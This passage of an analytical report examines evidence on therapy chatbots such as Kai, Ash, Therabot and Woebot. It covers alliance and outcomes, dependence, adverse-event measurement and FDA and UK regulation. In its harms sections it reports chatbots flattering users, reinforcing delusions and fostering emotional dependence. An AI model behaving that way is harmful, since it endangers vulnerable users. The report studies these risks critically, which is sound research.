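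The comparison with group therapy gives some reason to doubt that warmth explains the results. According to Dolan, students rated Kai to be as warm and professional as the human therapists in the trial, yet anxiety scores ended about two points apart. If the ratings are comparable, which is uncertain for the reasons given in the previous section, something other than perceived warmth must have produced that gap.

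### Why random assignment doesn't settle it

A computer randomly assigned students to Kai or a waiting list. Students on the waiting list had no program to rate, so the mediation analysis could only compare Kai's users with one another. Those comparisons are observational because how close users felt to Kai wasn't randomised. Users who felt close to Kai may have differed from those who didn't in many ways that also affect recovery.

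Participants differ in how soon they begin to feel better, which can affect how they rate a chatbot. Suppose a student starts sleeping well in the second week because her exams have finished. She gives the chatbot Kai some of the credit, keeps writing to it and rates it as warm and competent in week twelve. Her alliance, engagement and improvement are all high, although the alliance caused none of the improvement.

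Users' initial hope can also produce a correlation between alliance and improvement, even if neither affects the other. If hope correlated at 0.53 with both alliance ratings and improvement, it would alone produce a correlation of 0.53 × 0.53, or 0.28, between them, which is the full correlation found with human therapists.

Another problem arises when the same person rates both the program and her symptoms, since a good mood that day may make her answers to both questionnaires more favourable. This is less of a risk in the Kai analysis than in most, because the software counted the messages.

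Frequent use might also build trust in a chatbot and so strengthen the alliance, instead of a strong alliance leading to more use. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of users, those with higher scores on the Digital Working Alliance Inventory used chatbots more often (a correlation of 0.26 among 266 people). The researchers explicitly draw no conclusion about which causes the other.

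### Two studies of Ash

Ash is a generative chatbot from Slingshot AI. In the pilot by Hull and colleagues, which had no comparison group, 299 American adults with at least moderate symptoms used it for six weeks, with follow-up for up to a year. Users who rated their alliance with Ash higher on the WAI-SR in week two had improved more by week six. Alliance accounted for 9% of the variance for depression and 11% for anxiety, equivalent to correlations of 0.30 and 0.33, which are close to the figure for human therapy.

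Hull and colleagues' timing is better than the Kai trial's because participants rated the alliance in week two, four weeks before the outcome was measured. But two weeks is long enough for some people to start feeling better, and the published analysis doesn't mention adjusting for this early improvement. Hull and colleagues say their result replicates psychotherapy findings and cite Falkenström's study, whose main contribution was to make that adjustment. They measured symptoms in week two, so they should be able to make it too.

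The pilot also linked engagement to improvement, but the link is hard to interpret. The researchers first sorted participants by how their symptoms and social lives had changed. The largest group, 57% of the sample, were non-responders. Among the people who had improved, more use was then associated with larger falls in depression and anxiety. Use and symptom change were measured over the same two-week periods, so either could have come first. Three of the five researchers were current or former employees of the company.

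*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, followed 1,284 new users for four weeks, also without a comparison group. Among those still answering questions in week four, the average alliance score rose from 3.38 to 3.64 out of 5. The score comes from a single item, which asked how often the user and Ash were working towards mutually agreed goals. Users first answered it after their opening session or up to a week later, so even the first score reflects some experience of the program. Their two answers correlated at 0.39, which suggests that the single item is a rather unreliable measure.

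Sleep, life satisfaction and relationship satisfaction improved over the same four weeks by about as many standard deviations as alliance did. The researchers did not test whether the people whose alliance grew also slept better. The number of messages predicted a stronger alliance but did not predict any measure of daily functioning. The number of days on which people used Ash predicted both, but only weakly, explaining about 2% of the remaining variance in alliance and about 1% in functioning. A user can apparently write a great deal and feel more allied with the program without being better off in daily life. In the Kai trial, however, students who wrote more had fewer symptoms. The studies measured different outcomes, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a stronger alliance and more conversation always bring improvement.

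### Designs that could separate cause from effect

The simplest way to improve the study design would be to measure alliance before symptoms have had time to change, perhaps after the first conversation, and then adjust for any change between that rating and the outcome. People do form impressions that quickly. In *Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?*, perceived alliance rose after one brief interaction with a chatbot, though the researchers warn against equating this with the relationship in professional counselling. An early rating is less affected by early improvement in symptoms, but people who are hopeful from the start would still give higher ratings.

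Repeated measurements can remove stable differences of that kind by comparing each user with herself:

symptoms next week = her usual level + φ × symptoms this week + β × (alliance this week − her average alliance) + error

Suppose a user normally rates the alliance 3.5, but rates it 4.0 in week three. A within-person analysis tests whether her symptoms in week four are lower than her history and her week-three symptom score would predict. A naturally cheerful temperament would not bias the result, because it is already reflected in her usual symptom level and average alliance rating. But a friendship that began in week three could still raise her alliance rating and lower her symptoms a week later. Flückiger's 2020 analysis of human therapy took this within-person approach. There seems to be no comparable analysis of a therapy chatbot yet, although apps could collect weekly ratings far more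 easily than clinics.

The strongest design would randomise the chatbot's relational behaviour. Everyone would get the same exercises, in the same order and at the same length. For half the participants, the chatbot would also remember personal details, express sympathy and refer back to earlier conversations. If the warmer version raised alliance by 0.5 points and lowered PHQ-9 scores by an extra 0.4 points, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8 PHQ-9 points, per point of alliance. That calculation assumes that warmth affects symptoms only through the alliance. If people also did more of the exercises because the warmer version was more entertaining, the calculation would overstate the alliance's effect.

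Such an experiment would have to be very large. Suppose the warmer version raises alliance by 0.4 standard deviations, and the whole correlation of 0.28 from human therapy is causal. The expected difference in symptoms is then 0.4 × 0.28, or 0.11 standard deviations. Under the earlier formula for 80% power, detecting that takes about 1,250 people per group, more in total than even the Mexican trial of Mindsurf. A trial with 80 people per version would almost certainly fail to detect the difference.

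None of the existing experiments adequately tests whether a stronger alliance leads to improvement. The 2005 study of an animated exercise coach strengthened the alliance while holding the coaching constant, but the coach was meant to make people more active, so the study has little bearing on depression. In the pilot with Afghan women, instructions to listen supportively changed symptom scores relative to plain GPT-4, but the instructions also changed the content of the replies, not only the tone. When Woebot's makers replaced scripted replies with generative ones, bond scores ended up the same for both versions, so the study could not test whether a stronger alliance helped.

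### When a strong bond may be dependence

A user might also rate a chatbot highly because she has come to rely on it in place of people. The Kai trial has the most detailed evidence on this. The July paper compares the 51 loneliest users with the 71 least lonely, all at least one standard deviation from the average. The loneliest students wrote 2,490 words a week to Kai and spent 124 minutes a week on it, compared with 1,217 words and 61 minutes for the least lonely.

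Lonely students also benefited more. Kai's advantage over the waiting list on the GAD-7 was 2.9 points for students with high loneliness and 1.1 for those with low loneliness. On depression, the advantages were 2.1 and 1.2 points respectively. The researchers also measured attachment style, a person's habitual way of relating to others. Kai's advantage on anxiety was larger for students with an anxious style, who fear rejection and need reassurance (2.6 points, compared with 1.6 for those low on this trait). It was slightly larger for students with an avoidant style, who keep an emotional distance (2.4 points, compared with 2.0). The team had predicted larger benefits for both groups, although other researchers had assumed that avoidant people would trust such a program less.

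Shoshani and colleagues attribute these differences to how much people used the chatbot. In an exploratory model, loneliness, poor social support and insecure attachment together predicted more messages, which predicted a larger fall in anxiety. After accounting for the number of messages, those traits had almost no remaining link with improvement (−0.02). The team had not planned this analysis and advises caution. Group therapy also reduced anxiety more in lonely students, so part of the pattern may be unrelated to a bond with the chatbot.

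The same figures could also mean that a lonely student who spends two hours a week with Kai is less anxious because she no longer has to risk rejection. The researchers cite studies that linked strong attachment to a chatbot with more loneliness or less interest in human relationships, and warn that anxiously attached users may become too dependent. They hope that Kai's prompts to reflect on other relationships will help users connect with people. The trial's protocol (Reichman University) called for loneliness to be measured again after three months, which would help to test that hope, but the July paper analyses only the starting scores.

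Heavy use is not enough to diagnose dependence, because people also use a program more when they feel worse. That may be why heavier users of Rosie, the maternal health chatbot, were more anxious. A better sign would be continued heavy use without improvement by someone who is also seeing less of other people. Ash's users don't fit that description on average. Van Swearingen and colleagues found that after four weeks they left home slightly more often (5.1 days a week, up from 4.8) and were more satisfied with their relationships. In Hull and colleagues' pilot, the typical participant sent no messages in the second half of the year, but the average was still 14 a week. A small minority must therefore have sent a great many, and any dependence would probably be found among them.

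Dolan reports that Kai's users also became less inclined to seek traditional therapy. The researchers had predicted this in their registration, proposing that students would feel less need for therapy because they had improved. That is a weak explanation for the average user, whose anxiety and depression scores each fell by less than a point. Kai's convenience seems at least as likely a reason. Shoshani describes Kai as a "transitional bridge" that can steady people until they reconnect with relationships and clinicians. Students becoming less inclined to seek therapy is hard to reconcile with that description, although she also proposes a system in which AI handles everyday difficulties and professionals concentrate on the people who need them most.

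Other evidence is mixed. The Maxwell School's *AI is changing how people seek mental health support* reports that 28% of young adults who had previously seen a counsellor said they relied less on professionals after they began discussing their mental health with AI. But the Mexican women given Mindsurf became more likely to see a therapist. That result carries more weight because it comes from a randomised comparison and concerns what the women did, whereas the Kai trial asked students what they intended to do.

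A weaker intention to seek therapy may do no harm to many of Kai's users, since their symptoms were mild to begin with. It would matter most for the 53 who still had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more after twelve weeks, out of the 99 who started at that level.

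## Harms, software updates and regulators' evidence standards

A depressed student who puts off seeing a therapist because she has a chatbot may come to harm, but a group's average symptom score won't show that harm. Researchers have to look for it separately, and what they find depends heavily on the methods they use.

### Recording harm in a trial

In clinical trials, an adverse event is any unwelcome medical occurrence in a participant, whether or not the treatment caused it. It is serious if it kills the participant, threatens their life, puts them in hospital or leaves a lasting disability. A violent panic attack that passes at home is severe but not serious, while an overdose that leads to a night in hospital is serious even if the patient recovers fully. Researchers record events in every group before judging their cause, because distressed people have crises whether or not they use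 a chatbot.

The number of adverse events a trial records depends on how researchers collect them. If they wait for spontaneous reports, a user who lies awake after late-night conversations with the chatbot may never mention it, because she doesn't connect the two or thinks it too trivial. Researchers find more events through active questioning, which means asking everyone at fixed times whether anything has got worse, whether they have thought about self-harm, and whether they have cancelled an appointment or stopped a medicine. A trial can therefore look more dangerous because it checked for harm more carefully.

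Researchers can also calculate a deterioration rate, the share of people whose symptoms worsen by more than measurement error would explain. On the PHQ-9, that is a rise of about 6 points. A chatbot group could improve by an average of 3 points more than a waiting-list group even though 9 of its 100 members deteriorate, compared with 4 of 100 on the waiting list. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, and measurement error alone would make about 2% of unchanged people appear to deteriorate. But if the trial reported only averages, readers could not see the difference at all.

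Chatbots also leave a complete transcript, which few therapy trials have, so reviewers can find a bad reply even if the user ignored or liked it. The US Food and Drug Administration's advisers recommended in November 2025 that analyses consider false negatives as well as adverse events, according to the agency's summary of their meeting. One kind of false negative is a message about suicide that the safety software misses. Reviewers who read only flagged messages will not find these. Suppose the software correctly flags 45 messages about suicide, and reviewers find 5 more in a random tenth of the unflagged messages. The best estimate is then that the software missed 50 and caught fewer than half.

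### What the trials recorded

The chatbot trials described so far provide only part of this. Dartmouth's staff counted 28 times they intervened during the Therabot trial, but that count does not measure how many people were harmed, and some interventions may have prevented harm. The Mexican trial of Mindsurf found less severe depression among women with the app, which is reassuring about deterioration but provides little evidence about rarer crises. Kai's makers have clinicians review messages that software flags, but symptom scores would not show what this safeguard misses.

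Most studies of conversational agents also last twelve weeks or less, which limits conclusions about safety, according to Morgado's *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (2026). Morgado cites a meta-analysis of 14 trials of generative chatbots, with 6,314 participants, that found an average benefit of 0.30. Its prediction interval ran from −0.85 to 1.67, so a chatbot could still leave its users considerably worse off than the comparison group.

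### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose that none of 106 users, the number given Therabot, attempts suicide during a trial. If each user's true risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no attempts is (1 − *p*)^106. The highest risk that still fits the result, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^106 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/106) ≈ 2.8%

When a trial records no events, dividing 3 by the number of participants gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the event rate. This is called the rule of three, and for 106 people the limit is about 2.8%. At that rate, there would be about 2,800 suicide attempts among 100,000 users. There is no reason to think the true rate is that high, but the absence of attempts among 106 people doesn't rule it out. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take 3,000 users without an event. Even then, the limit would apply only to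 harms the researchers would have noticed, in the kind of people they enrolled, during the weeks they monitored them.

Showing that a chatbot raises a risk is harder still. A trial needs about 2,300 people per group, more than the whole Mexican trial enrolled, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in risk from 1% to 2%. Rare harms will therefore mostly be found after release, and only if someone is monitoring for them.

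### A review of 119 papers on harm

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026) is the broadest survey of possible harms. It covers 119 articles, selected from 3,137, and lists 22 types of risk and harm, including false information, flattery, emotional dependence, breaches of privacy and the reinforcement of suicidal or delusional thoughts.

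All 22 come from the 32 papers that report no data of their own. Thirteen of these mention data security, twelve mention false information and one mentions the sudden shutdown of a service. These counts reflect what worries academics and don't measure how often the problems occur. Diel and colleagues say that the rates, and the effects on users, remain unclear.

Of the 29 empirical papers on chatbots as mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented messages or standard test questions. These tests show that chatbots can respond badly to someone in crisis, but a real user might ignore the reply. The tests also tend to start with a blank conversation, whereas real users have a long history with the program, and replies can get worse as a conversation goes on. Only two of the 29 papers studied patients talking to a chatbot. Of the seven papers on so-called AI psychosis, six were conceptual.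 The other found that chatbots reinforced delusions more readily when the simulated user expressed them subtly.

The review reports finding no randomised trials, yet it describes one with 981 participants. The experimental conditions in that trial had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier or more dependent on average. Their heavier use may have caused the loneliness or dependence, or resulted from it. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the papers, included preprints, and deliberately left out benefits. Their list of harms can help researchers decide what to ask trial participants about, but it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

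News stories can't be used to estimate rates of harm either, because journalists report the most serious cases and don't know how many users were unharmed. ICT&health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) describes an analysis of 71 articles that covered 36 cases.

### The people trials leave out

Trial teams often exclude people with psychosis, mania or acute suicidal thoughts because they may need urgent care, which an untested program could delay. Morgado finds that schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are under-represented in research on AI in psychiatry generally.

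People can download a chatbot from an app store without a screening interview. Someone with early psychosis may not think he is ill, and may prefer a program to a doctor because it won't question him. A user who was mildly depressed when she signed up can become suicidal three months later, at an hour when other services are closed. Diel and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused the distress. A random sample of 106 ChatGPT users would have an 85% chance of including nobody with these signs.

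The chatbot company Yara AI shut down its mental health app over safety concerns. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) quotes co-founder Joe Braidwood, who wrote that when someone in crisis reaches out, AI is "Not just inadequate. Dangerous." This is his judgement, not a measured result. Refusing users in crisis also carries a risk, since some will turn to a general assistant with fewer safeguards.

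### What a trial validates

A trial tests one combination of model, instructions, exercises, safeguards and human backup. The human backup in the Therabot trial was unusually thorough, and Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* raises the question of whether it affected the results. Staff intervened so seldom that the backup may have had little effect on average depression scores, but the trial did not test the safety of a version without those staff.

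Newer models have also come out since these studies. The Chinese comparison with undergraduates used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the Afghan pilot used GPT-4 in January 2024, and the comparison of ChatMind with ChatGPT mostly used the late-2024 version of GPT-4o. Therabot's trial began in March 2024. By November 2026, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2. Newer models follow instructions better and make fewer factual errors, so old failures shouldn't count heavily against them. But better general ability doesn't guarantee a better treatment, and Diel and colleagues cite early independent analyses that found risks in ChatGPT after an update meant to improve safety.

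Repeating a full trial after every update would be impossible, since a year-long trial would outlast the model it tested. A bridging test is a smaller study that checks whether a new version still behaves like the one that researchers tested. It might replay old conversations, have clinicians rate the replies, and randomise a few hundred users to the old or new version. A sensible rule is to match the test to what the change could affect:

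| Change | What could differ | Reasonable test |
|---|---|---|
| New colours, corrected crisis numbers | Very little | Ordinary software checks |
| Reworded instructions, same model | Tone, refusals, response to crises | Rerun the full set of safety tests |
| New language model, same exercises and users | Almost any reply | Bridging test |
| Long-term memory or a companion personality added | Attachment, time spent, dependence | Bridging test with long follow-up, or a new trial |
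| Human monitoring removed | Who notices a crisis | New trial |
| New disorder, or teenagers instead of adults | Benefit and harm | New trial |

Bridging tests, like small trials, can miss rare failures. If a new version handles all 500 test messages about suicide correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% (the upper 95% confidence limit by the rule of three), and real messages will be more varied than the test set.

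Trials of purpose-built chatbots are weak evidence about general assistants, and even a trial of a general assistant may not reflect ordinary use. In the ChatMind study, the ChatGPT group had nine planned conversations, which is not how most people use ChatGPT, and the version tested has since been replaced. Evidence about general assistants will probably have to come from the companies' own usage data and from repeated independent tests, although neither can replace a comparison group for determining whether users recover.

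### The FDA's advisers in November 2025

The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who had refused therapy. The committee saw possible benefits, especially in places with few therapists. It wanted trials to enrol participants who resemble real patients and to measure outcomes suited to the condition, and it thought a waiting list might not be an ideal comparison. It also wanted patients to have a medical examination before being prescribed the chatbot, since drugs or a metabolic illness can cause the same symptoms as depression.

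The FDA then asked about harder cases: selling the program without a prescription, letting it diagnose depression by itself, extending it to other conditions and offering it to minors. The committee wanted high-quality trials run by independent investigators over a substantial period, and suggested that a program working alone might have to match one with human involvement. Members were more comfortable with mild symptoms than with moderate or severe depression. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, also reported hesitation about using the technology for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight.

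The committee wanted makers to keep tracking symptoms, use and adherence after release. It wanted labels to state that the program is not a human therapist and to explain how researchers had tested it, and several members thought that naming the underlying model would help. Few of the published trials would meet all these expectations. Most used waiting lists as controls, many involved the developer, and hardly any lasted long.

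### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers all of medicine. The agency states that the paper is not guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. It accepted comments until 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that it received hundreds.

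The paper would rank each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. A therapy chatbot would probably rank high on harm, since a wrong reply to a suicidal user could be fatal. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, telling users to consult a doctor would not lower the ranking of a program that steers them towards an action (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026).

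Testing would then resemble the way medicine assesses doctors. A developer would start with large sets of test cases covering ten areas of competence, such as recognising emergencies, staying within the program's role and coping with long conversations. Missing a crisis and refusing too much would both count as failures. The developer would then gather evidence from clinical settings in up to five forms: past patient data, silent running alongside normal care, sessions with trained actors, clinicians' ratings of real cases, and prospective studies, which could include randomised trials. Not every product would need prospective studies. Innolitics notes that the FDA would assess the finished product as people use it, not the language model alone.

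The most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports it, arguing that a trial tests only one version of a product and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. The argument has some force for harms because, by the rule of three, no affordable trial will detect a rare one. It is much weaker for benefit, because monitoring without a comparison group can't separate the effect of treatment from regression to the mean. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says the FDA has offered this exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

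How to regulate updates is also unsettled. Lenz points out that current rules call for new checks when a manufacturer changes a product's design, but a generative product's performance can drift without such a change. A supplier can also replace the language model inside another company's product. The FDA asked how manufacturers should detect such changes. One existing tool is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer specifies in advance which changes it will make and how it will test them.

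*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Covington, concludes that the agency doesn't intend to set a separate standard of evidence for generative AI products, but that formal policy could be months or years away.

### What the FDA has authorised

Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, checked the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in late September and found no generative chatbot for a mental health condition. In July the agency had cleared Motivista, a prescription program for some symptoms of schizophrenia, but Motivista doesn't hold conversations.

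A health department spokesperson went further, telling MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised no generative AI device of any kind. Innolitics disagrees, citing an UpDoc product that the agency cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says the product uses a language model for conversation while fixed rules determine the medical decisions, so the disagreement may be over what counts as a generative AI device.

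Some products can reach patients without authorisation. In July 2026 the FDA named the first participant in its TEMPO pilot, which exempts companies from review before sale while they collect data from real use. MedTech Dive reports that another participant, Limbic, provides CBT by telephone through an AI voice agent. The trial comparing Limbic Care with workbooks tested a chatbot, so it provides only indirect evidence about the voice agent. The FDA's device centre also says it is preparing guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

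### Britain's MHRA and NICE

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, while the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which ones to use. Under MHRA guidance from February 2025, a mental health program is a device if it has a medical purpose and does more than display fixed material. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would meet both conditions. Its maker must produce a clinical evaluation. Outside scrutiny depends on the device's risk class, and makers of devices in the lowest class certify their own products.

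NICE, by contrast, assesses whether a product is worth adopting. Its evidence standards framework, revised in 2022, places programs that treat a condition in the most demanding tier. For these programs, NICE expects studies that show a benefit over current care, evidence that the benefit occurs in practice, and a plan for tracking performance over time. In 2023 NICE conditionally recommended several digital therapies for adults with depression or anxiety while the NHS gathered more evidence. All included clinician support, and none was a generative chatbot.

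### Devices, wellness products and state laws

American developers can avoid most of the FDA's requirements by claiming only that their products ease stress, since the agency defines a device by its intended purpose. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) accuses many developers of doing this deliberately, and argues that a program which looks and acts like therapy should not avoid the requirements because of its label. A breathing app doesn't need a clinical trial, but developers can't extend that argument to a program that acts like therapy.

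The FDA's changes have so far slightly favoured developers. It updated its wellness guidance in January 2026, and MedTech Dive reports that the agency has loosened some limits on which products qualify. Covington notes that the August paper leaves open which generative products count as devices. This discourages companies from running good trials and advertising the results, because doing so brings obligations that competitors that make vaguer claims avoid.

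Illinois and Nevada banned AI from providing therapy in 2025, and Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. According to Fortune (2025), developers, policymakers and campaigners all consider this patchwork of state laws inadequate. A ban on offering "therapy" also does little to restrict general-purpose assistants that don't call what they offer therapy.

### Why Woebot closed

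Woebot had more published research than most of its competitors. In April 2025 its maker emailed users to say it would retire the app on 30 June (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). The FDA had given the company's program for postpartum depression a Breakthrough designation in 2021, which speeds up review but is not an approval. The company's products carried a notice that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved them (DiMe, *Woebot Case Study*).

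Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, attributed its closure to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). She also said that AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it (STAT, 2025, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*). Woebot's scripts were easy to inspect but had come to look old-fashioned, and a generative replacement had no settled route to authorisation.

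Her explanation is plausible but incomplete. The app had been available since 2017 without FDA clearance, so the rules did not force it off the market. They made it expensive to become a recognised treatment, and the company evidently couldn't earn enough without that status. Stricter evidence standards could drive more products of this kind off the market without affecting general chatbots, unless regulators also address what those chatbots do.

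Shutting down an app can also hurt its users. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 people who lost Soulmate, a companion app, when its makers shut it down. The interviewees compared the loss to a death, and some tried to rebuild their companion in another chatbot. Woebot's users had two months' notice of its closure and could download their conversations. It would have been worth studying how they fared afterwards, since many had started using the app because they were depressed or anxious.
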